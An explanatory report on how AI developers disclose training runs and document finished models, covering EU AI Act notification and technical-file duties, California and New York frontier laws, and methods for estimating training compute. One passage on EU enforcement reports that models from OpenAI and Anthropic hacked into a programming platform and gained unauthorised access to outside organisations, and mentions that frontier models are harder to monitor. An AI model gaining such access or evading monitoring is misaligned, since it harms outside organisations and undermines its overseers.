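# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Training Runs and Post-Release Model Documentation

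## What developers report about training runs and about finished models

Companies that develop large AI models disclose two kinds of information about them, either publicly or to governments. Training-run reports cover the computation, data and electricity used to make a model. Model documentation covers the finished model, such as its intended uses, test results and safeguards. Both began as voluntary practices, but the EU AI Act and several US state laws now require parts of them. How far such laws should go depends on what outsiders can learn from these disclosures about a model's risks, which depends on how developers make the model.

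### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The parameters start with arbitrary values, so the first predictions are worthless. A training run is the entire computation that turns those values into a working model.

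Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a run from beginning to end. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi did so for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), and released the data, the code and copies of the models saved at intermediate points. The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for any one token. (Models of this "mixture-of-experts" design send each token through only a few of their many specialised blocks, which saves computation.)

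Pretraining came first and took most of the computation. The team's software fed the model web text, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers in batches of about 34 million tokens. For each batch, it compared the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The team repeated this step 450,000 times, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, a stage it calls mid-training, which extended the length of text the model can handle to roughly half a million tokens.

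A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet good at following instructions or finishing a long task. Developers use two methods to teach it these skills. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever succeeded. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning to five copies of its largest model, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged the copies into one and finished with fine-tuning. The whole process took 13.3 days of computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead fine-tuned a specialist model for each domain, improved each specialist with reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model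 to imitate them (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

During the pretraining of the largest K2 model, the error sometimes jumped, and 40 times the team went back to a copy older than the latest one it had saved. The largest rollback undid 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training that is not part of the finished model.

Those chips are mostly GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Their work is usually measured as training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, so a figure such as 10^25 FLOP is a count, not a speed. Training compute rises with the number of parameters in use and the number of training tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had only 70 billion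 parameters but took more compute, 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 1.34 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest model, about 120 times the figure for GPT-3.

Some developers report GPU-hours instead, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires the chip's maximum speed and the run's utilization, which is the share of that speed the run achieved. Chips fall short of their maximum because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining, about 17,000 for fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning. These figures cover only the work that led to the released model and leave out tests, discarded runs and retries, so an estimate of the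 project's electricity use based on them would be too low.

### Inputs and finished models

Compute, data and energy are inputs to training. A developer can record them without testing the model, and a reader must still infer how the model will behave. DeepSeek, for example, reports that its larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. It also names the main types of text in the data. A reader can learn a good deal about scale from these disclosures, but hardly anything about whether the model would help a stranger break into a computer network.

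Developers document finished models in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short public document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document, normally published with a release, on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic issued a system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model that covered tests of hacking skill, evaluations under the company's own risk policy, and a long assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Readers can learn about a model's behaviour fairly directly from these documents, but only the behaviour that the developer thought to test and chose to report.

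Developers don't have to report on training runs and finished models in separate documents. The K2 Team put safety tests of its models in the same report as the token counts and training days. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has a guide to including carbon emissions, a training figure, on the card that documents the finished model. A document about a finished model can also give few details of its training. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, other datasets and synthetic data (text generated by software). *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, called the card lengthy but listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

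### When, and to whom

Before a training run starts, a developer could report the capabilities it expects the model to have as well as the inputs it plans to use. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) says a company could disclose the run's expected dates and FLOP, a description of the data, the location and energy source of the computing cluster, and the capability level it expects the model to reach. With advance notice, government institutes could have testers ready when training ends. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, adds that duration, compute, amount of data and predicted capability should be consistent with one another, so a mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions.

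A developer can make some reliable predictions about a model before its training is finished. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it forecast GPT-4's final prediction error shortly after the run began, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training ended, it also recorded forecasts of how often the model would solve sets of programming problems. Most of these were close, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest set, and OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Accurate forecasts of programming scores also don't show that a developer can forecast misuse.

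Developers can also test models during training, as the K2 Team did after each stage of mid-training, and they can revise their documents afterwards. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which discloses training inputs, is dated 2 September 2026. The company published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the finished model, the next day. Six days later it amended the card to explain what its alignment tests could not establish.

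"Post-release" is a loose description. Anthropic published the Claude Mythos Preview card although it had decided not to make the model generally available and gave access only to a limited set of partners. A duty that begins at release would not cover internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model in its own work without releasing it to anyone.

Proposals also differ in how they decide who should receive the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, tell only governments about the architecture, compute and data of current and upcoming training runs, because this information is commercially sensitive. Safety evaluations, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers who contribute reports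 of their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories can overlap, since a method for making a model safer can also be a trade secret about how to train it. Belfield prefers to consider each item separately and sometimes to divide its details between audiences. For example, a company could tell the public that its security meets its commitments and tell its government exactly what the security measures are.

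President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the federal government on their training activities and on the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. An amount above which a legal duty applies, like these, is called a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but US state laws now use compute thresholds to define frontier models. The EU AI Act uses a wider category, the general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Providers of these models must publish a training-data summary on the European Commission's template, and the Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

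### From datasheets to the GPT-4 report

Efforts to document AI systems predate frontier models. In 2018, researchers were concerned that software made by one group was failing people when another group used it on them. A test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph had found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) traced such failures partly to data and borrowed a remedy from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should and should not use it for. The 2020 version also asks how much computing, money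 and energy the collection took. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to answer by hand because they hoped the questions would make a dataset's creators think, and they did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

Timnit Gebru was also among the researchers who extended the idea from data to models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. The record would list intended and unsuitable uses and break down test results by group, such as age, sex, and combinations of the two. One of the paper's two sample cards compares successive versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but a later one did much better. The expected readers included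 software developers choosing a model for a product, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed much less disclosure about inputs. They wrote that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the toxicity card lists its data as proprietary. They also did not ask companies to reveal their training techniques. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading results, so they recommended outside audits as well. The format still spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards.

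For several years, developers of the largest language models disclosed more than a model card required. They published parameter and token counts for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, along with enough detail to work out the compute, which made a table like the one in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* possible in 2022. OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains exam scores, benchmark results and an extensive system card, but about how OpenAI built the model it discloses only that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Even its forecast graphs show compute only relative to GPT-4, which is set to 1. The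 company did say it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Outsiders had to estimate what the GPT-4 report left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the report for lacking almost all the details needed to understand the architecture, and used the published curves to estimate that the model would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens. That estimate depended on the assumption that GPT-4 followed the same scaling pattern as earlier models, which nobody outside the company could confirm.

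The break was not permanent, since OpenAI volunteered an input figure, besides the summary of training content, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Calculating the training compute would also require the length of the run and the utilization of the GPUs, and even a compute figure would not measure danger. The same questions arise for anything a law might make developers disclose, whether a FLOP count or a hacking test: who learns what from it about a model's risks, and can anyone outside the company check it?

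## What the laws now require

The EU AI Act requires developers to calculate the compute used to train a model and have the figure ready for the authorities. For the largest models, developers must report it without being asked, often before training ends. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a compute threshold only to define which developers they cover, and neither requires developers to disclose how much compute they used.

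### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without a numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one that companies can check more easily. The Commission expects a model to count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. GPT-3 would meet both conditions. The Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, but conceded that it is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

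The compute threshold has exceptions in both directions. A speech-to-text model trained with 10^24 FLOP is exempt if it can only do transcription well, and the rules still apply to a model below the threshold if it is widely capable. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act based on its own interpretation, so a developer near the threshold has good reason to follow that interpretation.

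The duties fall on the "provider", the company or body that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model are mostly exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then they need to document only their changes.

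The Act covers some models that companies use only internally. The FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and an AI company that keeps its newest model for its own research could cite that exclusion.

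Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took nearly four times that amount. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

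### Reporting a large run to the Commission

The Act's notification rule comes closest to requiring a training-run report. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it "becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can put the deadline before training starts. Companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission tells them in its guidelines to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then.

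A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP has to keep counting. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases the model, and a few months later does enough reinforcement learning to bring the total past 10^25. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pretraining, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The extra training therefore triggers the duty, even though no single stage exceeded the threshold.

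The notification can be short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. It does not have to cover the chips, data or electricity used. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform that the Commission also uses for incident reports and other filings under the Act.

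A provider can try to avoid the stricter duties by arguing that its model, although above the threshold, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. It then has to tell the Commission much more. Under the guidelines, it should include actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from the kind of extrapolation OpenAI used for GPT-4. The guidelines also strongly advise it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. A provider that accepts the classification can leave all of this out of its notification, so the most detailed notifications may concern the models that their developers consider least dangerous.

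The Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument against classification, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers an objection. If the Commission accepts the objection, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

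Very little of this reaches the public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models it treats as systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would not show how much compute went into any of them.

### What providers must keep on file

Providers keep all other training figures in documentation that they hand over on request. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, and separate information for companies that build products on the model. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

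Annex XI to the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, sets the minimum contents of the file for authorities. The file must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. It must also cover the source, selection and size of the training data, the computational resources, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum for downstream companies. It covers what they need to build on a model, such as its intended tasks, input limits and licence, along with the type and origin of the training data, but not compute, training time or energy.

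The annexes don't specify how exact a figure must be. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, is more specific. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, produced by a group that Oliver and Bommasani chaired, includes a Model Documentation Form that lists who receives each item. For several figures, the AI Office gets a more precise version than national authorities do.

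| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 3 to 6 months | Nothing |
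| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Training stages and reasons for design choices | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Type and origin of data | Categories | Categories | Categories |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Description | Description | Nothing |
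| Intended or prohibited uses | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

The rounding matters most near a threshold. A national authority that receives the figure "10^25" cannot tell whether the developer barely crossed the threshold or used several times as much compute. The AI Office can, and it also receives the number of chip-days by chip type, which gives it a second way to calculate the total.

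Downstream companies may object to the form's row on parameter count. Under Annex XII, they should receive the "architecture and number of parameters", but the form gives them only a range for the number, with a top category of "more than 1 trillion". Oliver and Bommasani note in the chapter's objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company could still argue that the annex entitles it to the exact number.

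Much of the form consists of short descriptions, with recommended lengths of about 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 300 for how the provider obtained its data. Officials can learn from these which methods a developer used, but they would struggle to reconstruct a run as complicated as K2-Horizon's, which involved five specialised copies and 40 rollbacks.

A provider can enter "N/A" in the form's energy entry if it cannot make an estimate because its computing supplier withheld critical information, but it should then explain what information is missing. The form does not require an energy figure for inference, meaning the use of the finished model. The provider instead reports the computation needed for a sample task of its choice, since the electricity used also depends on things other than the model.

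Two providers can also measure the same quantity differently. Article 53 allows the Commission to set common methods for measuring compute and energy, so that figures are "comparable and verifiable". Until it does, each provider is to describe its method on the form.

A provider that signs the Code must complete the documentation by the time it places the model on the market, keep it current, and store old versions for ten years after that date. It must give downstream companies their part of the documentation without being asked, and answer their further questions within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. Authorities receive information only on request. National authorities go through the AI Office, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the task. The AI Office therefore does not automatically hold a completed form for every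 model on the European market. Recipients must keep the information confidential. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing some of it, but does not require them to.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if anyone may use, modify and share the model, and if its parameters and information on its architecture and use are public. They must still publish the training-data summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open model above 10^25 FLOP normally has to prepare the full file. Below that level, the Act relies on openness in place of documentation. An outsider can download an open model and count its parameters, but cannot work out from it how much compute and energy were used or what the training data contained.

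### Further duties for the most advanced models

Providers of systemic-risk models must also produce evidence about how the finished model behaves. Article 55 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*) requires them to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Annex XI requires the technical file to include the evaluation methods and results, and to describe any adversarial testing and the work done to align the model.

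Companies that follow the Code's chapter on safety and security send some of this to the AI Office without being asked. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the documents submitted through EU SEND, including a Model Report and a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how a company manages severe risks. Providers that have not signed the Code are instead expected to report how they intend to comply.

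Providers of the most advanced models routinely send the AI Office a compute estimate, a Model Report and incident reports. They disclose the exact data volume, training time and energy use only when an official asks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the required documentation may not exist yet for some older models.

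The European Commission presented the change as modest. It said on its AI Act help site that "technical compliance dialogues" with providers were its first tool of choice, and that it would continue them and if anything step them up. The AI Office had been receiving information about advanced models through these dialogues and through notifications since the previous year. The Commission described its formal powers as a fallback for when dialogue is not enough. It can demand information, get access to a model for its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

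Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. The same ceiling applies to a company that ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

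The AI Office also opened channels for reports from people other than the providers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers, which an engineer could use to report a wrong compute figure, and a channel for downstream companies that suspect a model provider of breaking the rules. A week later, on 10 August, detailed procedures took effect for model evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts and the protection of confidential information.

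The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the authorities, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He had found the AI Office very cooperative during the first year. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation drafted.

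On 26 August a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told Euractiv that the questions dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 1 September the Commission confirmed the number. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, in The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The Commission did not name the recipients.

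These descriptions leave it unclear whether officials asked for compute or energy figures. Questions about "how they train their models" could cover the technical file or, equally, copyrighted data. Article 91 allows either, because in the European Commission's consolidated text it lets the Commission request any documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to assess whether a provider complies. A request is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, but it does not mean that the Commission suspects a particular company.

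The Commission has since paid more attention to incidents than to training inputs. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, none of which a figure for training compute would have answered. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

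The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. Their concern applies to the notification rule because a developer that puts its run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP need not notify anyone, so the Commission may have no figure to check unless it already has a reason to ask.

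### The federal duty that lapsed

The United States tried a more direct form of training-run report in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies above the order's thresholds had to report their training activities, their red-team results, how they protected training against theft and sabotage, and who held the model's parameters. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

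In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials also learn of large runs before they begin under the EU's notification rule, but they don't automatically send follow-up questions.

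The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty lapsed with the order. The reports would have gone to the government in confidence, so the public would not have learned how much compute a company used even if the rule had been made final.

### State laws that use compute as a gate

US states have since passed laws on frontier developers, starting with California in September 2025, followed by New York and Illinois. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a training run intended to exceed that amount. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a run the size of the largest Llama 3 model's would require notification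 in the EU but fall well below California's threshold. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

Once a developer is inside the law, the compute figure has no further role. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. None of these items is a training input. In content, the report is closer to a short system card than to the EU's technical file. (A separate California law, AB 2013, deals with training data.)

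Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security if they describe what they removed and why. Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. SB 53 therefore covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

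Since SB 53 does not require companies to register their compute, the state has no list of covered developers. Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. This probably matters little for the best-known laboratories, which publish frameworks and system cards anyway, but it matters more for a company that is close to the threshold and discloses nothing.

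Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the developers it covers, and requires them to publish a safety framework but not to disclose training compute. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, less time than California does, and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

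The table lists the main duties in the EU, California and New York. Breaching any of the EU duties listed carries a penalty of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (Article 52) | More than 10^25 FLOP, reached or expected | Compute estimate and method | Commission | Two weeks | EU penalty |
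| EU technical file (Article 53, Annex XI) | General-purpose model on the EU market | Design, data, compute, training time, energy | AI Office; national authorities through it | Ready at market entry; sent by the date in the request | EU penalty |
| EU downstream information (Article 53, Annex XII) | The same | Uses, limits, integration, type and origin of data | Companies building on the model | At market entry; further questions within 14 days under the Code | EU penalty |
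| EU training-data summary (Article 53) | The same, open-source models included | Summary on the Commission's template | Public | At market entry | EU penalty |
| EU systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Model classified as having systemic risk | Evaluations, risk reduction, security, incident reports | AI Office | Continuous; incidents without undue delay | EU penalty |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency report, internal-use risk summaries, incidents; no compute figure | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Report at release; summaries every three months; incidents in 15 days or 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
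| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incidents; no compute figure | Public; state authorities | Incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

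## How training compute is counted

Developers cannot measure training compute directly, so they estimate it from either the size of the model and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. The two methods usually give somewhat different estimates for the same run, but the total varies more depending on which computation developers include.

### Counting from the model

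For most language models, training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 combines the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that if the developer freezes a parameter during later training, it takes only 4 FLOP per token in total.

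Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the same figure that Meta published as its training budget.

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some, so the formula should include only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

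DeepSeek's published figures for its larger V4 model, 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% below the 10^25 threshold, so even a small omission from the formula could matter. The formula leaves out the compute used for attention, which relates each token to the others in the text and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and used passages of up to 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. When Erben and colleagues included attention at these lengths, they got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the simple formula gives. A correction of that size would put V4 above the threshold, although the right correction for V4 depends on its design and the length of its training texts.

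In its instructions for testing hardware on the Llama model, the chipmaker NVIDIA gives a similar figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training on one sequence. This is about 9% more than the simple formula gives for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the length in NVIDIA's worked example.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilization. A figure in GPU-hours already combines the number of chips and the running time. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, and if all of them had run throughout, training would have taken about 78 days.

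According to NVIDIA, the H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the format for which Meta reports its utilization. That utilization was between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%, the calculation is:

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP per second) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

An outsider can easily get two of these inputs wrong. The same chip has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so using that speed for the Llama run would double the result. Utilization is harder to find because many developers do not publish it. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%. With Meta's GPU-hours, that range gives 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An example in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines starts from the GPU-hours on a model card and assumes 50% utilization. The same assumption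 would put the Llama run at 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Why the two results differ

For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method gives a figure about 16% higher than the simple formula. Including attention raises the model-based figure to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which explains part of the gap. Lost time could explain the rest, because Meta's utilization figures describe chips that are busy training, while its GPU-hours may also include breakdowns and restarts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 466 interruptions stopped the run during one 54-day period, 419 of them unplanned. Meta puts useful training at more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the true share was between 92% and 93%, adjusting for lost time would bring the hardware figure to about 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP as well.

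This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the model card does not specify what the GPU-hours cover. They may include fine-tuning, but Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Such gaps also commonly arise when developers discard intermediate results to save memory and then calculate them again, which takes chip time that the simple formula does not count. This probably contributed little here, because Meta avoided it for most of its pretraining.

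The two methods are also not fully independent. To calculate utilization, NVIDIA takes the FLOP per sequence from the model's design, multiplies it by the number of sequences processed, and divides by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. A developer that uses this utilization to convert GPU-hours into FLOP is partly recovering its own model-based estimate, so a wrong count of active parameters would affect both results. An outsider who knows only the GPU-hours and assumes a typical utilization gets a rougher but more independent estimate.

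Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would be about 4.1 × 10^25 for the Llama run. The Commission accepts either method. A provider must judge, as best it can, that its estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, and it should document its assumptions and uncertainties.

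The two Llama estimates differ by no more than that margin, and both are far above 10^25, so the choice of method has no legal effect for them, though it can matter for smaller runs. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the figure is accurate to within 30%, the run may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

### Which computation belongs in the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For its 10^23 FLOP threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For its 10^25 FLOP threshold, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

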